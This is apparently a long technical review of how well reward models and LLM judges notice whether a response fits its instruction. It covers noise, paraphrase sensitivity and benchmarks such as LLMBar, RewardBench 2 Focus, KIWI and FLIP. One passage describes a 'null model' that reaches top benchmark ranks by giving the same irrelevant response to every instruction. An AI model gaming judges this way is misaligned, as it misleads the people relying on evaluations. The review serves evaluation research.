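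Xu and colleagues measured how much a solution's score changed, up or down, when they altered the input. Removing the question changed scores the least. Pairing the solution with a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them the most, especially on a set of simple word problems. The ranking of solutions to the same problem also stayed fairly stable without the question.

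They then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four maths test sets. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8.

| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
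| Llama, scoring outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the smaller Skywork model, removing the question lowered the average from 66.5% to 66.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On two of the four test sets, the model chose slightly better without the question. The Llama models lost more but kept most of the benefit of selection.

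A grader can choose well without the question because all the candidates are attempts at the same question. Suppose a problem says a farmer has 12 sheep and buys 5 more. One candidate writes 12 + 5 = 17 and another writes 12 + 5 = 18. A grader can reject the second without seeing the problem, because the solution restates the numbers. The grader would need the question to catch a solution that started from the wrong numbers, but if few candidates make that mistake, the question adds little. Mao and colleagues found a related pattern outside maths: preferred responses often still outscored the others after the prompt was replaced.

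When given the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection at all, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all its benefit. A grader that ignored the question would have made the same choices whichever question it received, so these models clearly use the question when they have one, even though they can often manage without it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models put a solution's internal coherence ahead of understanding the problem. That may be right, but the sensitivity to altered numbers is partly desirable. If the farmer buys 7 sheep instead of 5, 12 + 5 = 17 is no longer correct and its score should change a lot. The measurements record only the size of each change, not its direction, so they don't show whether the scores changed correctly.

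Best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence of whether a grader checks the instruction. To test this, a developer has to include a candidate that answers a different question well, or keep the same candidate and change the question.

### One response for every instruction

A cruder test is to give the same response to every instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model", a program that does this with text unrelated to the instructions. It reached top-ranked results on three popular benchmarks that use LLM judges: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The benchmark designers' existing controls for length and style did not prevent this.

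A response that never changes can't earn its score by fitting the instruction, so the points must come from the text alone. However, the researchers were trying to cheat. Their result shows how badly a judge can fail under attack, but not how often it misses an irrelevant answer in ordinary use.

At least one of these benchmarks has since changed. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the code for Arena-Hard v2.0 uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge and judges each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. This guards against a judge that favours whichever response comes first. It would not by itself stop a constant response from scoring well, because the text is the same in either position. A newer judge may be less likely to give such a response a high score, but that needs testing. A simple check would be to enter a few constant responses in every leaderboard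 and see whether any of them ranks well above the bottom, although this can only catch texts that somebody has thought of trying.

### Newer graders

The drops that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured under related prompts show that more recent reward models do detect a change in the instruction. They are not directly comparable with the results from Shen and colleagues, because the prompts and measures differ.

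*RMGAP* (2026) tests finer distinctions. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, one response defines armed robbery in terse, formal language, and its prompt asks for a precise legal definition. Another is casual and wordy, and its prompt asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

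Judging generic quality barely helps the grader in this design. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so its top choice would be right for only one of the four styles. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%, with 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7%. These reward models therefore do adjust to the request, but they still make many mistakes when the responses differ mainly in style. The scores could be slightly too high, because the model that wrote the prompts was given the responses and may have reused their wording.

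Evidence about LLM judges is less direct, because several recent tests change the text under review rather than the instruction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote two responses for each of 493 combinations of a conversation and a criterion, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged each response separately. It gave the right verdict on both responses in 37.7% of cases, the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%, and the same verdict to both in 44.4%. Random guessing would average 25%, 25% and 50%, so the small judge did only slightly better than chance. The largest current models may do better.

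Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on judging whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They made small edits to the claims, some changing only the style and others changing how much the claim asserted, such as turning an improvement "in this basin" into one "in all basins". Human annotators decided which way each meaningful edit should move the verdict, so the test did not rely on one model to check another.

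The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They noticed more often when an edit made the claim cover more cases than when it only made the claim more certain. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should always report the two figures together, for the same reason that a tester needs both paraphrases and neighbouring instructions. A judge that misses a change from "may improve" to "consistently improves" in a claim might also miss a small change in an instruction, but the experiment does not test this.

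Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included two current frontier judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in the experiment that subtracts each prompt's average score before selecting responses. The subtraction lowered the human-rated helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.10 points for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku, on a scale from 0 to 4. This suggests that these judges' scores carry useful information across prompts, which makes instruction comparisons with them more meaningful. The experiment didn't measure how often either judge would catch a well-written answer to a similar instruction.

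### How far verdicts move when the meaning stays the same

An LLM judge reads both the user's request and a judging prompt, which explains how to grade the response. Most recent studies of paraphrasing reword the judging prompt. They are relevant to comparing instructions because they measure how much a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to whether the response did what the user asked.

Some verdicts change even when the instruction isn't reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each for 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of difficult tasks caused most of the reversals. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely, and randomised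 the order of the responses, so some reversals may reflect a preference for one position.

The usual way to reduce randomness is to set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output each time. This lowered the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning and tried it on ten tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, but each majority verdict came from 20 trials, so the changes are less likely to be random variation.

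In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate the effect of rewording from ordinary randomness on a larger scale. They gave 880 items to 25 judges. Each judge saw an item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the judging prompt. One pair of wordings asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They measure the effect of rewording as the judge's rate of agreement with itself when the wording stays the same, minus its rate when the wording changes.

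| Task | Average cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the response people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Rewording the judging prompt changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answers more often on coherence than on factuality. When the wording stayed the same, the model gave the same answer 100% of the time on factuality and 99.8% of the time on coherence. When the wording changed, these figures dropped to 95.6% and 79.2%. A judge can therefore look almost perfectly reliable when a tester runs it twice with the same prompt, and still depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

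Much of the difference between tasks comes from the rating scale. A five-point scale gives a judge more chances to move to a neighbouring score, and most of the disagreements on coherence were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The drops for preference and relevance are also less certain than they look. The 25 judges come from only eight developers, and after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, the researchers could not establish that either drop exceeded 2 points.

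A judge that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts can appear unaffected by rewording, because its agreement rate has less room to fall when the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ignored any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. They also withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one supposed paraphrase reversed the meaning of yes and no, so judges that correctly reversed their answers were counted as inconsistent.

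Subasic, Levert and colleagues report much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They tested five models on 12 datasets, with five versions of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs of the same prompt and averaged 0.40 across reworded prompts, although the paper also gives an overall figure of 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

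Kappa and simple agreement can differ widely for the same judge. If a judge answers yes to 95% of items, two unrelated runs would agree about 90% of the time because both nearly always say yes, but kappa would be zero. The two studies also differ in their models and tasks, and Subasic and colleagues compare five wordings at once, some of which change the judge's role or the context as well as the phrasing. Human raters scored the equivalence of the study's prompts at 76 out of 100, so a few of the disagreements could be reasonable responses to slight changes in meaning.

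Both studies find that judges are more consistent on questions with more definite answers. Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.69 for whether an answer is supported by the evidence and 0.28 for open-ended quality on a scale from 1 to 10. This is mildly good news for checking compliance, which often has a definite answer. A tester is probably better off asking a judge whether the response did what the user asked than asking for an overall score.

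Some edits to a judging prompt change the grading criteria as well as the wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* compares eight versions of Arena-Hard's judging instructions, some of which put factual and technical accuracy ahead of helpfulness. A judge should change some of its verdicts when the priorities change, and a tester who counted those changes as noise would underestimate the judge's reliability.

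Rewording the user's request can also affect a grader. *reWordBench* paraphrases the request and both responses, for example by changing "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". The preferred response should stay the same, but a standard reward model's accuracy fell by about 5 points on ordinary chat and reasoning, 7 on harder chat and 12 on safety. The reworded responses may have caused some of this loss.

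### How large a margin has to be

An instruction margin contains the noise from every score that goes into it. Yagubyan estimates that repeated scores of the same response have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. This gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of

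√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85,

and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The invented grader described earlier gave the answer about cyan, magenta and yellow a 7 under its own question and a 4, a 6 and a 2 under three neighbours. With this much noise, the hardest-neighbour margin of 1 could easily be due to chance. The mean margin of 3 is much less likely to be, because averaging the three neighbouring scores cancels part of their noise and leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

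Noise also makes the hardest-neighbour margin too low on average, because the margin subtracts the largest neighbour score. If all three neighbours deserve the same score, the largest of their noisy scores will usually be above it, by about 0.5 points on average here. A noisy judge can therefore appear less sensitive to the instruction than it is, and adding neighbours makes this worse.

Repeating the grading reduces noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski average ten ratings from the Claude judges for each response. At the noise level in the example, averaging ten ratings under each instruction would shrink the margin of error for the difference between two scores from 1.7 to about 0.5 points. For pairwise verdicts, Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 trials was enough, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, though the hardest cases needed far more trials.

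Repeating a judgement can't remove the effect of the judging prompt's wording, because every repeat uses the same words. The tester also has to vary the wording and check whether the margin remains. Using every version multiplies the cost, but Subasic and colleagues found a selective method that kept 86% of the gain in robustness from using all five versions, at about twice the cost of a single prompt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) is more exhaustive. Five judges each evaluate an item under six conditions, including a reversed order of answers and different judging criteria. The resulting 30 judgements per item help to identify which items have fragile verdicts.

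When graders give verdicts rather than scores, the natural test is to compare how often the verdict changes after meaningful edits and after harmless ones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, verdicts changed after 31.9% of meaningful edits and 5.5% of harmless ones, so most of the response to meaningful edits was not noise. If verdicts had also changed after 30% of harmless edits, almost all of that response could have been noise. The same comparison can be made between neighbouring instructions and paraphrases. Ideally the same person or model should write both, since a judge might otherwise react to the style of the rewriting.

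Random errors in the margin largely cancel over hundreds of responses, so even a noisy grader can give a good estimate of whether one chatbot follows instructions better than another. But errors don't average out when a developer uses a single margin to accept or reject a response, so a grader that convincingly passes a test of average sensitivity can still be too erratic for this use.

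## Can a judge reject a polished answer to a different instruction?

Comparing two responses is hardest when the wrong one looks better. A grader that rewards generic quality then does worse than guessing, because it favors the more polished response. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues built a test called LLMBar from such pairs. Its results are outdated, since the best judge they tested was the original GPT-4, but later benchmarks have reused its pairs and its method.

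### Building a misleading pair

LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses. The 100 natural pairs come from existing collections of judged responses, and the researchers edited them until one response in each pair was objectively better. One instruction, for example, was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean reversing its word order or its meaning. The researchers reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, so that "Covered with snow were the trees" was clearly right.

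The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the researchers designed them to mislead judges. The largest group, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. Making one took four steps:

1. Take an instruction from a public collection and find a neighbouring instruction in the same collection.
2. Have a weak model, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answer the given instruction. For the other response, take the collection's own answer to the neighbouring instruction, which came from a stronger source: ChatGPT, another OpenAI model or a person.
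3. Show both responses to four judges built on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discard the pair if most of the eight verdicts are right.
4. Check the surviving pairs by hand, and correct or discard any without a clearly better response.

The second step makes the wrong response likely to be more polished, and the third keeps the pairs where this fooled the judges.

In a second group of 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In a third group of 47, GPT-4 wrote the wrong responses by attempting the given instruction in a deliberately unhelpful way. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response is "There was an independence referendum." The wrong one is a long paragraph about the region's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the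 referendum.

People had little trouble with these pairs. The 94% agreement between experts comes from a sample of 80 pairs, which the researchers gave to project colleagues who had not helped select them. The experts agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones.

### How the judges of 2023 did

The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right, averaged over both orders of presentation. The combined prompt adds three kinds of help, described below.

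| Judge | Natural, plain prompt | Neighbor, plain prompt | Neighbor, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 69.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 35.8 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 38.1 |

GPT-4's mistakes mostly persisted when the order of the two responses was swapped. With the plain prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.6% of the Neighbor pairs. Given its accuracy, this means it chose the wrong response both times on about 31% of pairs, while its verdict changed with the order on only about 10%.

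ChatGPT's score of 17.9% is partly due to the third step. Suppose a judge gets 800 out of 1,000 candidate pairs right. If a tester keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the judge scores zero on the finished test, despite being right on 80% of the original pairs. We therefore can't infer from a score far below 50% on filtered pairs how often ChatGPT would have chosen the wrong response on neighbouring instructions in general.

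The filter may also have selected some pairs for the wrong reason. In the pair about the surface area of a cube, the researchers corrected the weak model's answer from 144 to 96 only after the ChatGPT judges had seen it. A judge could therefore have preferred the other answer because it gave a correct general formula instead of a wrong number, not just because it was more polished.

LLaMA-2 scored only 19.0% even though it wasn't used in the filtering, so the filter's direct effect on ChatGPT can't fully explain the low scores. But if the two models have similar preferences, they will tend to misjudge the same pairs. These scores are safer to use for comparing judges or prompts on the same pairs than as failure rates.

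Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm. The one trained on human preferences got 38.1% of Neighbor pairs right, and the one trained on language models' preferences got 17.9%. The ChatGPT judges in the filter also came from AlpacaFarm, so the second reward model may have learned the same preferences that the filter exploited.

### Prompts that helped

The first kind of help is a set of rules. The judge must put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. Adding these rules alone raised GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor pairs from 64.2% to 78.7%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. GPT-4 could evidently spot many of the mismatches, but with the plain prompt it was asked only to pick the better response.

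In the second method, the judge writes up to three questions about what a good response to the instruction needs before it sees the candidates. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 asked whether the response gave exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and beneficial, and whether it left out everything else. This is an early form of checking requirements separately. The rules and these questions together reached 83.2%.

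The third kind of help is a reference answer, which the judge writes itself. A judge that has worked out 96 for the cube can see that the answer should be a number, not a formula. The judge reached 80.6% with rules and a reference, and 85.4% with all three kinds of help. The increase from 83.2% without the reference to 85.4% with it is about three pairs, too few to show that the reference added anything once the judge had criteria.

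Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict did not help, and with the rules in place it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 75.0%. The researchers found that the explanations often favoured the more polished response even more strongly. Later models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

The combined prompt also didn't help with the pairs where the wrong response is an unhelpful attempt at the given instruction. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 76.6% to 72.3%, a difference of two pairs. This fits the purpose of the rules and criteria, which is to direct the judge's attention to what the instruction asks for. They help less when the judge has to decide whether an attempt at the right task is good.

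A reference answer can make a large difference when the task is unusual. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared answers to two-digit sums in base 9, a number system in which 8 + 1 is written 10. It chose the right answer 21.3% of the time when given only the rules, as if it were often working in base 10, and 93.5% of the time when it also used criteria and a reference answer it had written itself. A judge that misread the instruction when writing its reference answer would repeat the mistake in its verdict.

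Another test comes closer to separating compliance from quality. Its instructions ask for an unhelpful response, so the response that would normally be better is wrong. With the rules, GPT-4 chose correctly 97.5% of the time and LLaMA-2 5.9%. The researchers had filtered these pairs against ChatGPT too, but the gap shows that by 2023 a strong judge could choose an unhelpful response when the instruction plainly asked for one.

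### Chat Hard

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes all 419 LLMBar pairs in a set called Chat Hard, along with 37 pairs of chatbot responses that had received similar ratings.

Many reward models that did very well on ordinary chat did poorly on Chat Hard. One model based on Mistral-7B scored 97.8% on ordinary chat and 50.7% on Chat Hard. ArmoRM, the overall leader at the time, scored 96.9% and 76.8%. The ordinary pairs mostly compared a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, so preferring the more polished response raised a reward model's score on them but lowered it on Chat Hard.

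A Chat Hard score only partly measures how well a grader handles neighbouring instructions, because only 226 of the 456 pairs include a response to one. A reward model that guessed at random on those pairs and got 95% of the others right would score about 73%, close to ArmoRM's result. Researchers who want to measure this ability need the separate scores for each group of pairs.

The set remains in use. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters scored 82.6% on Chat Hard. The judge first lists the differences between two responses and labels each one as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria and applies them to both responses. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 76.1% on Chat Hard but did better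 than the judge on ordinary chat, with 96.1% against 89.4%.

These results are hard to interpret because the LLMBar pairs have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them or on data made to resemble them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the original RewardBench and the new version, and found signs that other developers' reward models had become tuned to the original.

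### The Focus set

RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, has 1,865 items in six sets. One set, Focus, succeeds Chat Hard and has 495 items, each with one instruction and four responses. For each item, Malik and colleagues took a prompt someone had typed to a chatbot and had a language model alter it slightly. The right response answers the original prompt, and the three wrong ones answer altered versions. The grader has to rank the right response first, so guessing would score 25%.

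One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong responses discuss the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their long-term environmental effects, and the change in American public opinion. The correct response is about the same event, so a grader that only matched broad topics would have trouble choosing it.

Focus follows LLMBar's idea but leaves out two of its most demanding steps. Malik and colleagues did not select for items that fooled a judge, and they checked the construction method by hand rather than every item. The responses come from eight models ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, without LLMBar's rule that the wrong response must come from a stronger source. These choices avoid the distortion that filtering causes but make the items easier, because the wrong responses need not look better than the right one.

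A grader might be able to pick the right response without using the instruction. The right response answers a prompt that a person wrote, while the wrong ones answer prompts that a model rewrote, and this difference could show in the responses. A simple control would be to have graders score the four responses without seeing the instruction. Any accuracy above chance (25%) would have to come from the responses alone. Researchers have also used Focus to test backward inference, which guesses the instruction from each response.

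Another set in RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following, tests smaller failures. Each of its 160 prompts carries an added constraint, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. One response satisfies the constraint and three do not, as checked by a program. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model to try to keep their general quality about equal, whereas LLMBar makes general quality misleading.

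The table shows the percentage of items that some of the leading graders got right in the 2025 results.

| Grader | Type | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| URM | Reward model | 97.6 | 45.0 |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 97.0 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 86.2 | 41.9 |
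| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 80.5 | 61.9 |

Comparisons published in late 2026 still rely on graders of this generation. *VERA* (2026), an October study on adapting LLM judges, uses the 2025 scores for LMUnit, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 as reference points. The table is therefore a poor guide to today's frontier judges, which may well score higher.

Newer graders are not always better. In November 2026, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) reported overall RewardBench 2 scores of 68.2% and 69.5% for two small reward models, compared with 84.1% for the best Skywork model in 2025. The two models score accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context separately, then take a plain average. The separate scores are easy to inspect, but averaging them lets generic quality make up for a failure to comply. For example, a response that loses two points on compliance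 can recover them by gaining one on clarity and one on coverage.

Training that improves a judge on Focus can also make it worse elsewhere. On Focus and the four other sets unrelated to safety, the small judges trained with *VERA* did better than those trained with two other methods. On the safety set, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 81.4% when trained with one of those other methods.

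### Why reward models can beat larger judges

An 8-billion-parameter reward model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on Focus by 18 points, although Gemini is far ahead on the benchmark's maths items. Training data appear to explain much of this. Malik and colleagues used the same starting models to train reward models on two preference datasets, one from the developer Skywork and one from the Tulu project. The table gives their Focus scores.

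| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Tulu 70B | 63.2 | not reported | 77.8 |

The Skywork data helped every starting model that the researchers trained on it alone, even though it is less than a third the size of the Tulu data. Using a larger model did not make up for the difference in data. With Tulu data, the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. The difference in data may also help explain why the Tulu 3 reward model reacted so weakly to wrong prompts in the tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

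Whether a judge can reject an answer to a similar instruction depends heavily on its training pairs. Some developers now deliberately build pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction, as in the Self-Taught Evaluators method. A judge trained this way could do very well on Focus by learning to recognise that kind of mismatch, and still miss others.

### What a pass shows

A grader with a high Focus score can usually find the on-target response when the alternatives answer noticeably different questions, but it may still not notice when a response misses a detail. The Skywork model that got 98.4% on Focus failed a third of the items with precise constraints, and Claude Opus 4 failed more than half.

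Judges also struggle with differences in style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 96.4% on Focus but averages 70.0% on *RMGAP*, where the four responses address the same subject in different styles. GPT-4 had earlier shown a similar weakness in LLMBar. When it was given added constraints on the wording of a response and told that these took priority over quality, it chose correctly 46.6% of the time with the rules and 55.6% with the combined prompt, both close to chance.

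A grader's Focus score is only loosely related to how useful the grader is for choosing responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87), but Focus scores correlated less strongly. The researchers think this is because those benchmarks don't directly require the skill that Focus tests. The candidates for each question are also all attempts at the same prompt, as in the best-of-N tests on maths problems described earlier.

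A reward model's Focus score is even less closely linked to the performance of chatbots trained with it. The Tulu 8B reward model trained only on Skywork data scored 93.7% on Focus, but its chatbot averaged 57.0 on nine tasks. Six reward models built from the same starting model but trained on Tulu data scored lower on Focus, yet their chatbots averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues attribute such gaps to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the chatbot.

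### Judging one response alone

All these tests include a better response for comparison. In ordinary use, a judge often sees only one response and must decide whether it is acceptable. Malik and colleagues came closer to this by asking judges to score each of the four responses separately from 1 to 10. The judges tended to give several responses the same score. The published result for each judge comes from whichever method worked better, separate scoring or a direct choice among the four, so a high result does not show that separate scoring worked.

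The LLMBar results on separate scoring are more encouraging. With the plain prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4 gave both responses in a Neighbor pair the same score about 32% of the time. With each tie counted as half right, its accuracy was 63.8%, almost the same as with direct comparison. With the combined prompt, ties dropped to 9% and accuracy rose to 85.1%. But the test only measures whether the right response scores higher. A judge that gave the right response a 9 and the wrong one an 8 would pass, but it would approve both if the threshold for approval were 7.

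*KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of single responses, with no second response for comparison. People with experience in language-processing research asked chatbots to revise long answers to research questions and rated whether each revision followed the instruction. GPT-4 judged 186 of these revisions with 63% accuracy. When other people rated a sample of revisions, they matched the original ratings 80% of the time.

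GPT-4 erred mostly by approving unsatisfactory revisions. It called 75% of the revisions good, while the users had approved only 47%. The published figures imply that it accepted about 61% of the revisions that the users had found unsatisfactory. Showing it ten similar examples with their ratings raised its accuracy to 68% and made it much stricter. It then accepted about a quarter of the unsatisfactory revisions but rejected about 41% of the good ones. These results are also from the 2023 GPT-4, and newer judges should do better, but a high score on pairwise comparisons would not reveal this kind of leniency.

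The failures in *KIWI* are also less obvious than an answer to a different question. In 31% of the unsatisfactory revisions, the main complaint was a change that the user had not asked for. One user asked for no more than three sentences on each method's advantages and disadvantages. The chatbot shortened those paragraphs, but it also added a new one and removed information from elsewhere. A judge comparing this revision with a cleaner one might notice that the cleaner one left the rest of the text alone. A judge that sees only one revision has to check it against both the instruction and the old text.

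## Can the instruction be recovered from the response?

A judge that scores responses one at a time has no better response to compare each one with. Backward inference is one way around this. It hides the instruction, has a model guess it from the response, and compares the guess with the real one. If the response answers a different question, the guess should look more like that question.

This method was used early on to check programs that look up documents and answer questions about them. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI model an answer, had it write several questions the answer might be responding to, and averaged their similarity to the real question. Given pairs of answers to 50 questions about recent events, this method chose the same answer as human annotators 78% of the time, versus 52% when ChatGPT rated the answers from 0 to 10. But ChatGPT wrote the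 worse answer in each pair after being asked to answer incompletely, so the comparison mainly tested for missing content.

### One guess and a count of shared words

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* turns the idea into a general-purpose grader called FLIP. A language model reads only the response and writes the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction. The model needs no preference data or special training.

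By the Bayes identity given earlier, the response that makes the instruction easiest to guess is also the one most specific to it. FLIP does not compute the probability of the instruction given the response, and relies on one guess being much more likely than the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a page about the causes of a war, but "They're red, green, and blue" could answer a question about light, a computer screen or a company's logo. The researchers therefore left out the part of RewardBench 2 with one-word answers. They also left out the safety part, where the right response is often a refusal.

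To measure overlap, FLIP puts both texts in lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the guess's words that appear in the real instruction, and recall is the share of the real instruction's words that appear in the guess. The reward is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in guess + words in instruction)

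One of the paper's examples comes from the Precise Instruction Following set. The user asks "What's the root meaning of politics" and adds "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence." The full instruction has 13 words after the clean-up. Given one response that obeys the emoji constraint, the model predicts an instruction that begins "Explain the meaning and development of the term 'politics' over time" and ends "including an emoji representation of politics". The prediction has 14 words and shares five with the original ("meaning", "politics", "emoji" and "of" twice), so F1 is 10/27, or 0.370.

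The other response has an emoji only after its last sentence. The instruction guessed from it is "Define politics, including its origins and main topics of study." Two of the guess's 10 words, "politics" and "of", also appear in the actual instruction, so F1 is 4/23, or 0.174.

FLIP correctly prefers the first response, but the constraint contributes little to that preference. Neither guess refers to the end of every sentence. If the model had left the emoji out of the first guess, F1 would have been 6/22, or 0.273, and the first response would still have scored higher. Its remaining advantage would come from the word "meaning", which appears only in the first guess because that guess happens to start with "Explain the meaning" and the second with "Define".

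Word overlap can also rank a similar but wrong instruction above a paraphrase of the right one. If the real instruction is "What are the three primary colours in subtractive colour models?", a guess that changes only "subtractive" to "additive" is the wrong question but scores 0.89, while "Name the primary colours used for mixing inks" is nearly the right question and scores 0.25. This matters less in practice than the example suggests, because one model writes all the guesses and tends to word them alike.

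The researchers tried other measures of similarity, but none did better than F1. With four Qwen3 models writing the guesses, F1 gave 37.4% accuracy over four parts of RewardBench 2. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, gave 36.1%, and similarity ratings from a 32-billion-parameter language model gave 31.8%. The researchers suggest that measures of meaning score related but different requests too highly, such as a request for a list of three causes of the French Revolution and one for an overview of the Revolution that focuses on its causes. Tied ratings, which count as errors, may also explain part of the language model's low accuracy.

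### Good at topics, poor at constraints

The researchers tested FLIP with 13 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with three ways of using the same models as judges: scoring each response, choosing between pairs, and choosing from the whole list. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2 for FLIP and for the best judging method on each set. Guessing gives 25%. The last two columns leave out items on which the method gave no usable verdict.

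| Set | FLIP | Best judging method | FLIP, usable verdicts | Best judging method, usable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Maths | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 |

When all items count, the best judging method averages below chance on every set except Focus, largely because ties and unreadable verdicts count as wrong. This scoring is fair for a developer who needs an answer every time, but it makes FLIP look better at judging than it is. Among usable verdicts, FLIP has a large advantage only on Focus, where the wrong responses answer altered versions of the prompt. On the other sets, FLIP and the best judging method are within about two points of each other. This comparison is rough because each method is scored on a different selection of items.

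FLIP does well on Focus because a response about another subject leads to a guess about another subject. Constraints are much harder to infer from a response, whether it obeys or breaks them. If a user asks for fewer than 50 words and gets 40, the guesser has no particular reason to infer a word limit from the short answer. FLIP also prompts the guesser not to add assumptions that go beyond the response. The guess will probably omit the word limit whether or not the response kept to it, and then the limit cannot affect which response wins.

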